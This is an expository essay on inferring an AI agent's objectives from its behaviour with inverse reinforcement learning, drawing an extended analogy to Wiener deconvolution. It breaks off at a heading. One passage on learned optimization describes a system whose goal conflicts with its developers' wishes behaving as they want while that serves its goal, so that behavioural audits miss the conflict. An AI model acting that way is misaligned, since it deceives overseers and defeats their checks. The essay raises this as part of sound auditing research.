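# Inferring an AI system's objectives from its behaviour: deconvolution, noise and bounded rationality

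## Recovering an objective from behaviour as an inverse problem

To infer an AI system's objectives from its behaviour, an observer works backwards from records of what a trained agent did to an objective that would account for them. An agent here is any program that picks actions one after another, such as a game-playing network, a robot controller or a language model that operates a computer. The observer may want to predict what the agent will do in untested situations, or to check whether its objective matches what the developers meant to build.

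Engineers call this kind of task an inverse problem. They know how causes produce effects, and they work back from an observed effect to its cause. A familiar example is deconvolution, which recovers a sharp photograph from a blurred and grainy one. Simply undoing the blur makes the grain much worse. The Wiener filter limits the added grain, but it requires knowledge of the blur, the noise and the statistics of typical pictures. Reward inference looks a good deal like deconvolution, and which lessons carry over to AI agents depends on how close the resemblance is.

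### A robot with one parcel

Suppose a delivery robot stands in a lobby with a parcel. It can leave the parcel at the front desk, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or carry it into a corridor, which earns nothing. From the corridor, it can deliver the parcel to the addressee's office for a reward of 2 or drop it in a storeroom for a reward of 0. Both end the task.

The lobby and the corridor are *states*, and the options in each are *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. Here every action has one certain outcome, but outcomes can also be uncertain, as with a corridor door that jams one time in ten. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. A *policy* gives the probability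 that the agent takes each action in each state.

The *value* V of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, and Q is the same quantity for a state together with a first action. Both depend on how the agent acts afterwards. If it acts as well as possible, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s

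The corridor therefore has a value of 2. From the lobby, carrying the parcel on has a Q of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and leaving it at the front desk has a Q of 1, so the best policy is to carry it on and deliver it to the office.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy or a set of observed actions and infers a reward. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) then gave three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic observer who has only a finite set of recorded runs. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).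 For example, if the parcel robot's owners replace the corridor with a lift, the old policy contains nothing about lifts, but the reward still ranks the office above the desk.

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL. Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its route quality improved by 16 to 24%. The goal was better routes, so a wrong reward that produced them would do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish this purpose, imitation, from preference elicitation, where the inferred reward has to match the agent's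 actual preferences. Auditing an AI system requires preference elicitation, which is much harder.

### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a *behavioural model*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts that function. Most of the literature uses one of three behavioural models.

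Under *optimality*, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. The robot carries the parcel on every time.

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so that

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its policy approaches the optimal one. With β = 1 the robot carries the parcel on from the lobby 69% of the time, and once in the corridor it picks the office 88% of the time. With β = 5 it carries the parcel on from the lobby 98% of the time.

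Under *maximum causal entropy*, the agent maximises a slightly different quantity, the discounted sum of reward plus a bonus for randomness equal to 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, but its Q includes future bonuses. With β = 1, the corridor is now worth log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13 instead of 2, because the robot has a choice to make there, and the robot carries on 71% of the time. The difference of two percentage points is small, but it can be larger in problems with long chains of choices.

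The three models' formulas are more alike than their explanations of why behaviour looks random. Rawat and Rust note that the Boltzmann model, as Bayesian IRL uses it, computes Q as if all later choices were perfect, and so treats random choice as error in optimising. Maximum causal entropy is mathematically almost the same as the economists' model, in which the agent never randomises but reacts to things the observer cannot see. For example, a robot that responds to whether the office lights are on will look random to anyone whose records leave out the lights. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus is useful in practice because it lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, so every possible record has some probability under the model. All three models still assume that the agent is doing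 its best, apart from some noise.

### Which objective does IRL estimate?

Knowing the reward that developers used to train an agent does not settle what the agent's objective is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three things: the training reward (the "base objective"), a goal that the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions (the "mesa-objective"), and the objective that the system appears to optimise (the "behavioral objective"). The paper defines the last of these as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. IRL therefore estimates the reward that best explains the behaviour, and any conclusion about the training reward or an internal goal needs a further argument.

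An agent can behave in ways its training reward would not favour, because training constrains it only in the situations that occur in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but they lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to current systems, in which a model trained to label code as correct or incorrect may learn to give either the right label or the label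 a human engineer would give. If the engineers labelled all the training code correctly, the model behaves the same way in training whichever it learned.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the gap using agents whose training rewards they had set. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, 96 of them on one goal object and then on another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent they fitted one score per object, using the Boltzmann assumption that the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting. A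 compact set of preferences therefore summarises what these agents do outside training, although nothing in training required that. Agents trained on a second goal kept some preference for features of the first, so their preferences did not simply match the last training reward. The test is lenient because it checks only which object the agent chose more often, not whether the Boltzmann formula gives the right probabilities.

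A system's internal goal can also differ from its behavioural objective, and it may have no internal goal at all. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but a reward inferred from its "actions" is no evidence that anything inside it searches or plans. An agent that does have an internal goal may pursue it badly, or may pursue it well while its behaviour suggests a different goal. For example, a system whose goal conflicts with its developers' wishes could behave as they want for as long as that serves its goal, and IRL on records of that behaviour would return roughly the reward they hoped to find.

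### Why the observed actions are not the best ones

An observer who knew the agent's objective would still see the agent take actions that do not serve it best. This has three causes, which need different treatment.

One source of error is finite observation. If the parcel robot carries on with probability 0.69, the frequency observed over ten runs will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Over a thousand runs, it will typically be off by about 1.5 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so enough runs will make it as small as needed.

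Another is deliberate randomness. Language models are the obvious case: the network computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a "temperature" the operator sets. A thousand runs, or a million, will only confirm that the robot leaves the parcel at the desk 31% of the time. An observer who assumes optimality has no good account of that 31%, while one who knows how the agent randomises can write it into the behavioural model. (Knowing a language model's sampling temperature does not amount to knowing β. The two correspond only if the network's scores are proportional to Q, and nothing guarantees that.)

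Systematic error, from imperfect training or imperfect planning, is the cause that does real damage. Suppose the robot looks only one step ahead. In the lobby it compares an immediate 1 with an immediate 0, and with β = 1 it carries the parcel on just 27% of the time. In the corridor it behaves as before and picks the office 88% of the time. Suppose also that an observer assumes full planning with β = 1 and already knows that the desk is worth 1 and the walk nothing. To explain the 27%, the observer must conclude that the corridor is worth 0. To explain the 88% as well, the observer must then assign a reward of 0 to the office and −2 to the storeroom. The true rewards are 2 and 0. The wrong rewards reproduce every observed frequency exactly, so more runs would only make the observer more confident in them.

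A single experiment can contain all three. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and estimated its policy from ten runs per grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. More sampling would not average out such an association.

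### Well-posed problems, and the comparison with deconvolution

The standard definition, from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, is that a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Reward inference can fail all three conditions.

*Existence* is the least serious problem, but sometimes no finite reward reproduces the observed frequencies. The Boltzmann model gives every action a nonzero probability, so it cannot match a frequency of zero. In about two out of five sets of ten runs, the parcel robot with β = 1 never uses the storeroom.

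*Uniqueness* fails badly. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's article notes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, state that under all three standard models many rewards fit even a perfectly known policy. Some recent work therefore searches for the set of all compatible rewards, an approach described in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024). This set is a single well-defined answer, but it is less useful for prediction because, as Lazzati and Metelli stress, rewards from the same set can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

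*Stability* fails whenever two very different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, because a small error in the records is then enough to make us infer the wrong one. Deconvolution has the same problem with fine detail that the blur has almost erased.

| Role | Restoring a photograph | Inferring a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The sharp picture | The reward function |
| Blur | What the lens does to any picture | The behavioural model, including β, the discount factor and the transitions |
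| Data | The blurred, grainy picture | Observed action frequencies |
| Noise | Grain from the sensor | Chance variation from finite observation |
| Prior | Statistics of typical pictures | Assumptions about which rewards are likely |
| Wrong blur | Correcting for a different lens | Systematic error that the model leaves out |

Of the three causes of imperfect action, only finite observation belongs in the noise row. Deliberate randomness is part of the blur, and β roughly sets the blur's width. If the observer has not modelled a planning error, they are assuming the wrong blur.

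One large difference is that blur is linear, while the map from reward to policy is not. A picture twice as bright gives a blurred picture twice as bright, and the blur of two superimposed pictures is the sum of their separate blurs. Wiener's formula depends on this linearity. In the parcel robot's case, doubling all the rewards moves its chance of carrying on from 69% to 83%. Under the Boltzmann model, raising the storeroom's reward from 0 to 1.9 doesn't change the robot's behaviour in the lobby, because its choice there depends only on the best option in the corridor. Raising the reward above 2 does change it. Each step of the comparison therefore has to be tested on the decision process itself.

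## Wiener deconvolution and the amplification of noise

### Blur, echoes and the transfer function

Suppose a microphone picks up a voice directly, and then again 10 milliseconds later after it has bounced off a wall and lost a tenth of its strength. If x(t) is the voice at time t and y(t) is the recording, then apart from noise

y(t) = x(t) + 0.9 × x(t − 10 ms)

This is a *convolution*. Each moment of the recording is a weighted sum of the voice at that moment and at earlier ones, with the same weights throughout. A blurred photograph is a two-dimensional convolution, in which each point is a weighted average of nearby points in the sharp picture. *Notes on Images and Communication* (Martynov, 2026) calls this pattern of weights the point spread function, which is also the shape of the smudge that a single point of light leaves on the sensor.

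The effect of the echo is easiest to work out for a pure tone. A tone of 50 hertz repeats every 20 milliseconds, so its echo arrives half a cycle late. The peaks of the echo fall on the troughs of the direct sound, leaving 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 of the tone's strength. At 100 hertz the echo arrives exactly one cycle late and adds to the direct sound, making the tone 1.9 times as strong. In both cases the echo changes the tone's strength but not its frequency.

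Any sound is a sum of pure tones, and its Fourier transform gives the strength of each. The echo multiplies each frequency in the voice by its own factor, and these factors make up the *transfer function* H. In a picture, regular stripes correspond to tones, with broad stripes as low frequencies and narrow stripes as high ones. Blur hardly changes the broad stripes but nearly erases the narrow ones. If the blur averages each pixel with its neighbour, black and white stripes one pixel wide turn an even grey, so H is 0 for that pattern.

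With noise from the microphone or sensor included, the relation at each frequency is

Y = HX + n

where X is the frequency's strength in the original, Y is its strength in the recording and n is the noise. (In general these are complex numbers, so that they can carry a wave's timing as well as its strength. At 50 and 100 hertz, H happens to be an ordinary real number.)

### Dividing by a small number

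Someone who knows H can try to recover X by dividing the recording by it:

Y/H = X + n/H

Dividing the recording by H recovers the voice exactly, but it also divides the noise by H. At 100 hertz, this roughly halves the noise. At 50 hertz, it makes the noise ten times as strong, which increases its power a hundredfold because power is proportional to the square of strength. Where H is 0, the recording contains only noise at that frequency, and the division is undefined.

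Division by H works badly for photographs because, as Campagne (2026) explains in *Blind Deconvolution in Astronomy*, sensor noise in a simple model has the same power at every frequency, while H approaches zero at high frequencies. In Campagne's example, division by the correct H amplifies the noise in a Hubble Space Telescope image so much that it swamps the picture. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) note more generally in *Wiener Filtering* that division boosts precisely the frequencies where the measurement is weakest compared with the noise.

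Hubble is also the standard example of successful deconvolution. Its main mirror was too flat at the outer edge by about 2.2 micrometres, and astronomers sharpened the early images by deconvolution, using a blur calculated from measurements of the mirror. Engineers later installed corrective optics in front of the cameras. Martynov regards the optical correction as the better kind of fix because it removes the blur before the noise enters, and so doesn't amplify the noise.

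### Wiener's compromise

Norbert Wiener encountered noise amplification while trying to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) described early designs that predicted straight flight very well but overshot enormously when the aircraft turned, because they responded too strongly to high frequencies in their input. He concluded that a designer has to give up some accuracy for stability, and he looked for the best compromise between the two.

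Wiener needed a measure of error and chose the mean squared error because it made the mathematics manageable, though he knew it had faults. A shell that bursts 100 yards from the aircraft is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away, but the squared error of the second miss is hundreds of times larger.

Wiener's general theory first circulated as a classified wartime report, and he published it in 1949 as *Extrapolation, interpolation, and smoothing of stationary time series*. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had solved a closely related prediction problem shortly before him. In *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Wiener recalled that the prediction problem led him to filtering, the problem of recovering a message from the sum of the message and noise when the statistics of both are known.

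Deconvolution adds the blur. Instead of dividing by H, we multiply the recording by some gain G, chosen separately at each frequency, and take GY as the estimate of X. The error is then

GY − X = (GH − 1)X + Gn

Let S be the average of |X|² over the kinds of signal we expect, and let N be the average of |n|². These are the signal power and the noise power at the frequency in question. If the noise is uncorrelated with the signal, the cross terms average to zero when we square the error, which leaves

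mean squared error = |GH − 1|² S + |G|² N

The first term is signal that the filter fails to restore, and the second is noise that it lets through. A gain of 1/H makes the first term zero and ignores the second. A gain of 0 does the opposite. To find the best gain in between, we set the derivative to zero, which gives H*(GH − 1)S + GN = 0, where H* is the complex conjugate of H (and equals H when H is real). Solving for G gives the *Wiener gain*:

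G = H*S / (|H|²S + N)

Substituting this back gives the smallest error that any gain can achieve, SN / (|H|²S + N).

When |H|²S is much larger than N, the signal is still strong after the blur, and the gain is close to 1/H. When N is much larger, the gain is close to 0. The comparison uses the signal's power after the blur, so a loud voice doesn't help at a frequency that the echo cancels.

Oppenheim and Verghese mention another way to derive the same filter. The first step removes the noise from the recording as well as possible but leaves the blur, by multiplying each frequency by |H|²S / (|H|²S + N). This number, between 0 and 1, is the share of the recording's power at that frequency that comes from the signal. The second step divides by H. The Wiener filter is therefore the naive filter multiplied at each frequency by that share.

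### A worked example

We return to the 50 hertz tone, with S = 1 and N = 0.01, and vary the strength of the echo. Ignoring the recording and always guessing zero gives an error of S, or 1, which is a useful benchmark.

| Strength of the echo | H at 50 hertz | Error after dividing by H | Error with the Wiener gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No echo | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
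| 1 | 0 | Division impossible | 1 |

With no echo, the methods perform almost equally well. At H = 0.1, dividing gives the same error as guessing zero, while the Wiener filter uses a gain of 5 instead of 10 and halves that error. At H = 0.01, dividing gives a hundred times the error of guessing zero, while the Wiener filter uses a gain of 0.99 instead of 100 and has an error of 0.99.

The filter has avoided a much larger error, but its error of 0.99 is only slightly lower than the error from discarding the recording. At H = 0 the recording contains no trace of the tone, and no method that works on that frequency alone can recover it.

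More data reduces the error, but slowly where H is small. Averaging K recordings of the same voice, each with independent noise, divides N by K. At H = 0.01, it takes 100 recordings to bring the Wiener error down to 0.5 and about 10,000 to bring it down to 0.01. At H = 1, a single recording achieves an error of 0.01. The number of recordings needed for a given error grows as 1/|H|², so no number is enough where H = 0.

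The Wiener estimate is also biased. Its average power is |H|²S² / (|H|²S + N), which is always less than S when there is noise. In the example it is 0.5 at H = 0.1, so the restored tone has on average half the power of the original. In a photograph, the same effect removes real detail along with the grain. *DAWN* (Pan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in restoring noisy pictures, where concentrating on the blur amplifies the noise and concentrating on the noise over-smooths the picture.

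### The same formula from Bayes' rule

The Wiener gain is also what Bayes' rule gives when both signal and noise are Gaussian, that is, when both follow bell curves. Suppose that before hearing the recording we think X has mean 0 and variance S, and that for a given X the recording has mean HX and variance N. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a probability for X that is proportional to

exp(−½ [ |X|²/S + |Y − HX|²/N ])

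This is another bell curve, the *posterior* distribution, which describes what we should believe after hearing the recording. Its mean is at its peak, where the expression in square brackets is smallest, so we set the derivative to zero and get X/S = H*(Y − HX)/N. Rearranging gives X = GY, where G is the Wiener gain. The variance is SN / (|H|²S + N), which equals the smallest mean squared error.

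So each error in the last column of the table is also a statement of how uncertain we should remain. At H = 1 the recording reduces a variance of 1 to about 0.01. At H = 0 the posterior is identical to the prior, and an estimate of zero comes entirely from what we believed beforehand. (The same will be true of priors over rewards, wherever behaviour carries little information.)

The posterior mean is not a typical signal. *MIU2Net* (2026), a paper on mapping the mass in the universe from distorted images of galaxies, calls the Wiener filter poorly suited to inferring cosmology, because a statistic computed from the filtered map is not the most probable value of that statistic.

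If the signal isn't Gaussian, the Wiener filter is still the best linear filter, but a nonlinear method may do better. Campagne trained a neural network on up to 40,000 galaxy images with simulated blur and noise. In some difficult conditions the network beat a classical filter much like Wiener's, even though the filter was given the correct blur and noise level and the network was given neither. One plausible reason is that the network had learned what galaxies look like, whereas a Wiener filter uses only the signal's average power at each frequency.

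### What a wrong noise level costs

All of this assumes that the designer uses the true N. The formula for the mean squared error holds for any gain, so it also gives the price of using a wrong one. Oppenheim and Verghese rewrite it by completing the square, which for this problem gives

mean squared error = SN / (|H|²S + N) + (|H|²S + N) × |G − best G|²

The first part is unavoidable and the second is the penalty for the wrong gain.

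Suppose the true noise power is 0.01, as before, but the designer believes it is 0.0001. At H = 0.01 the designer uses a gain of 50 instead of 0.99. Half the signal is missing, which contributes 0.25 to the error, and the noise contributes 50² × 0.01 = 25. The total error is about 25, compared with 1 for guessing zero.

Suppose the designer makes the opposite mistake at H = 1 and believes that the noise power is 1. The gain is then 0.5 instead of 0.99, which halves the strength of a nearly perfect recording. The error is about 0.25, when it could have been 0.01.

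Understating the noise can do more harm than overstating it. Overstating it pushes the gain towards 0, and the error never rises above S, the error from guessing zero. Understating it pushes the gain towards 1/H, and the error can rise as far as N/|H|², which grows without limit as H shrinks. At H = 0.01, a designer who assumes less than about half the true noise power already does worse than guessing zero.

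Misjudging the signal power has the same effect, because the gain depends only on the ratio N/S. Overestimating the signal power by a factor of 100 gives the same filter as underestimating the noise power by the same factor.

A crude noise model sometimes does almost no harm. *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem* (2024) filters a slow sine wave covered in Gaussian noise. Replacing the noise spectrum (the noise power at each frequency) with a single average value barely changed the filtered wave. The example has no blur (H = 1 at every frequency), so understating the noise can at worst leave the recording as noisy as it was. *Scalar dissipation rate measurements in a starting jet* (2015) also found that imperfect models of the noise and of the signal's finest detail had little effect on measurements of a fluid jet.

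*On the Robustness of the Bayes and Wiener Estimators under Model Uncertainty* (2015) also proves that the ordinary Wiener filter for the assumed statistics minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows only that the true statistics lie within a certain distance of the assumed ones. The result holds for a particular measure of distance between probability distributions. It supports the choice of filter but sets no fixed limit on the error, and even the smallest achievable worst-case error can be large when H is small.

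Someone inferring a reward can easily make the more dangerous error, which is to underestimate the noise. An observer who counts only chance variation as noise will lower N as the runs accumulate, even though any planning errors stay the same size. If enough runs have reduced the chance part to 0.0001 and planning errors still contribute 0.01, the observer is in roughly the same position as the designer with the gain of 50.

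### What the designer has to supply

The Wiener filter requires the transfer function H, the signal power S and the noise power N at every frequency. Campagne compares the filter to an oracle because it requires the power spectrum of a true image that nobody has seen. *Image Reconstruction Techniques in Neutron and Gamma-Ray Spectroscopy* (2018), which deals with maps of the Moon's surface composition, also warns that people often don't know the signal and noise spectra in advance.

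Engineers work around this in several ways. Martynov suggests estimating S from similar images, or from parts of the image where the signal clearly dominates, and N from empty background, from calibration frames or from frequencies so high that the blur has removed the signal. In *Characterization of Next Generation Power Over Fiber Systems under Cryogenic Conditions* (2026), physicists wanted to recover the arrival of individual photons from the output of a light sensor. They measured the electrical pulse that a single detected photon produces to get H, and averaged 5,000 recordings of noise alone to get N, but their formula uses an adjustable constant in place of a measured spectrum for S.

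Such constants are common. Pan and colleagues use a version of the filter with one fixed number in place of N/S, and they note that the noise level in real photographs is typically hard to determine. Their problem is harder still because they don't know the blur either. Inferring an agent's objectives without knowing how rational it is poses a closely similar difficulty.

A wrong H distorts the recovered signal even without noise. If the echo has strength 0.9 but the designer believes it has strength 0.99, the designer divides the 50 hertz tone by 0.01 instead of 0.1, making it ten times too loud.

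An observer of an AI agent can obtain N more easily than H or S, at least for chance variation, because N depends largely on the number of runs. An engineer can calibrate a camera by photographing a test chart. The equivalent for an agent would be to watch one whose objective is already known, but knowing the training reward isn't enough to know the objective, as Brown and Young's agents showed.

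### Linearity, stationarity and independent noise

Even with the right H, S and N, the derivation holds only if the processes are linear, the signals are stationary and the noise doesn't depend on the signal. *Fingerprinting the effects of hyperfine structure on CH and OH* (2019) lists these conditions and applies the filter to the infrared spectra of the two molecules.

The parcel robot's policy already failed the *linearity* condition. Oppenheim and Verghese give an example in which a signal reaches the observer through something other than a fixed blur. A channel multiplies each value of a message by a random number that has an average of zero and is independent of the message. The received values are then uncorrelated with the message, so the Wiener filter, which is the best linear filter, always outputs zero. But if we also know that the random number is always +1 or −1, we can square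 each received value to get the exact square of the message value, losing only its sign.

*Stationarity* means that the statistics are the same everywhere in the signal. Wiener deconvolution also requires the blur to be the same everywhere, but in telescopes with a wide field of view, stars near the edge often smear differently from those in the middle.

Wiener's own tests show how much depends on stable statistics. He computed a predictor from one recorded flight and compared it with a simple rule that extended a straight line through the aircraft's present position and its position ten seconds earlier. Both predicted 20 seconds ahead, and a prediction within 40 yards counted as a hit. On the flight that supplied the statistics, Wiener's method scored 43 hits and the simple rule 41. On a second flight, Wiener's method scored 48 and the simple rule 53. Wiener's method still seemed to have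 a slightly lower mean squared error on the second flight, so it fell behind partly because minimising squared error is a different goal from scoring hits. Two flights are not much evidence, and Wiener thought a proper study would need tens of them and probably hundreds. Still, he believed a prediction method has to work on flights other than the one used to design it, and he wrote that whether statistics are stable enough for that was "a question of fact".

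*Independent noise* is noise whose strength does not depend on the strength of the signal. The noise in photon counts is not independent, because photons arrive at random and the fluctuations grow with the brightness. Martynov therefore also teaches Richardson–Lucy deconvolution, which uses the statistics of photon counts and recovers the picture by repeatedly correcting an estimate of it.

Counts of an agent's actions also break the rule. Over ten runs, the typical error is 15 percentage points for an action that the parcel robot takes 69% of the time, but about 4 points for an action that it takes 98% of the time. The reward sets those probabilities, so it also sets the size of the noise.

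## How errors in observed behaviour become errors in the inferred reward

For one very simple agent, reward inference is deconvolution. We start with that agent and add the complications of real behaviour one at a time to see how each affects an error.

### An exact case

Suppose a robot patrols a ring of rooms. It always moves from room s to room s + 1, and from the last room back to the first, and it collects a reward R(s) in each. The value of a room is then

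V(s) = R(s) + γR(s + 1) + γ²R(s + 2) + …

This is a convolution because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on are the same in every room. A room's value includes rewards that the robot has yet to collect, and rewards further in the future count for less.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a ring like this, with 50 states and a single reward at state 25. If that reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, it also raises the value of the states before it, so the value climbs gradually to about 1 at state 25 and then drops to about 0.006 at state 26.

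Undoing the convolution is easy. A room's value is its own reward plus γ times the value of the next room, so

R(s) = V(s) − γV(s + 1)

On the 50-state ring, this subtraction gives zero everywhere except at the sudden drop, so the estimated values must reproduce the drop accurately. In the paper's experiments, a fit that smoothed broadly across states had a lower average error on test states than narrower fits, but it missed the drop. Subtracting neighbouring values in that fit would spread the reward over several states.

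Two extreme reward patterns give the limits of the transfer function's gain. If every room has a reward of 1, every room has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the values alternate too, with a size of 1 − γ + γ² − … = 1/(1 + γ). All other repeating patterns have gains between these two. At γ = 0.9, the gain ranges from 0.53 to 10.

Inverting it multiplies each pattern in the value estimates by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. The range is the same as for the echo of strength 0.9, because subtracting 0.9 of a neighbour's value differs from adding an echo only in sign. The inversion looks harmless, since at worst it nearly doubles an error.

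The catch is that values are much larger than rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in every room, each value is 10. If we know each value to within 5%, with independent errors, the typical error is 0.5. The subtraction combines an error of 0.5 in V(s) with one of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in γV(s + 1), which gives

√(0.5² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.67

A 5% error in value has become a 67% error in reward. At γ = 0.99, the values are 100, and the same 5% error produces an error of about 7 in a reward of 1.

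The observer learns the average reward around the ring very well, but has a poor idea of which of two neighbouring rooms is better. Suppose the rewards vary independently from room to room with a variance of 1, and the value errors have a variance of 0.25. Dividing by H leaves a squared error of 0.25/10² = 0.0025 in the constant pattern and 0.25 × 1.9² ≈ 0.90 in the alternating one, where guessing zero would give 1. Wiener's gain reduces the error in the alternating pattern to 0.47.

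### Beyond the ring

The Fourier method still works if the robot sometimes slips or drifts, as long as it does so in the same way everywhere. *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (2020) applies this to navigation. When transitions look the same from every state, they change only the amplitude and phase of a wave.

Most decision problems are less regular, but for a fixed policy the values still depend linearly on the rewards. If P is the table of transition probabilities under that policy, then V = R + γPV, and so

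V = (I − γP)⁻¹R = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

*What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) proves the expansion, in which the ring's weights reappear. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ the *successor representation*, whose entries give the discounted number of future visits to each state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that I − γP always has an inverse because γ is below 1. Therefore, no pattern of rewards disappears from the values altogether, and H is never 0.

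Unlike the patrol robot, an agent that can choose its route will change it when the rewards change, so P depends on R and value is no longer a linear function of reward. Value may also no longer be the smoothed copy of reward that it is on the ring. In a toy problem, *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) found that the optimal value function varied more abruptly between nearby states as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.99, whereas on the ring a higher γ makes value vary less abruptly.

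An even bigger obstacle is that nobody observes V. The patrol robot walks in the same circle whatever the rooms are worth, so we can't infer their value from its behaviour. Choices do carry information, but only about differences in value between actions, because an agent has no reason to act differently if every action in a state becomes better by the same amount.

An optimal agent's choices show which action is better, but not by how much. Zhu and colleagues write this as a list of inequalities, one for each alternative the agent passed up. Errors in the record therefore either leave the inequalities unchanged or reverse some of them. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the agent seems to pursue conflicting goals, their unmodified method will probably return a reward of zero everywhere.

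*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both extend an earlier bound by Metelli and colleagues on how errors spread under optimality. In the multi-agent version, for every reward R that fits the true policy and transitions, there is a reward R̂ that fits the estimated ones and satisfies

|R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ × [wrongly used action] + γ × (sum over s′ of |V(s′)| × |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|)

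The square bracket is 1 if the estimated policy sometimes takes an action that the agent never takes, and 0 otherwise. The factor ζ represents how much worse that action could be. The last term is the error from misjudging the environment. At γ = 0.9, a five-percentage-point error in the chance of reaching a state worth 10, rather than one worth 0, makes this term 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The theorem guarantees only that some compatible reward is close to the true one, and an observer may well pick a different one.

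### The rewards that fit a random policy

A Boltzmann-type agent reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions depend on the sizes of the differences. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a against b, using natural logarithms.

To get from there to rewards, we take an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model, whose policy is π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s). Since Q is also the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′,

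R(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows π, at least roughly, but doesn't know V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function f of the state can take V's place. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result in both directions for continuous states. The compatible rewards are exactly those of the form

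R(s, a) = f(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s) − γE[f(s′)]

We can check this on the parcel robot with β = 1. In the corridor it picks the office 88% of the time, and the corridor's value is 2.13. The formula gives the correct rewards, 2.13 + log 0.88 = 2 for the office and 2.13 + log 0.12 = 0 for the storeroom. With f = 0 everywhere, it gives −0.13 and −2.13, which still differ by 2.

Observing the agent for longer in the same environment does not determine f, so for now we hold f fixed and ask how an error in the estimated policy π affects the inferred reward. As Cao and colleagues note, estimating the policy and inverting it are separate tasks. We estimate the policy by dividing the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of times it was in s. The inversion then takes the logarithm of that fraction and divides by β. If f and the transitions are known, counting errors affect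 the inferred reward only through this logarithm.

### Rare actions

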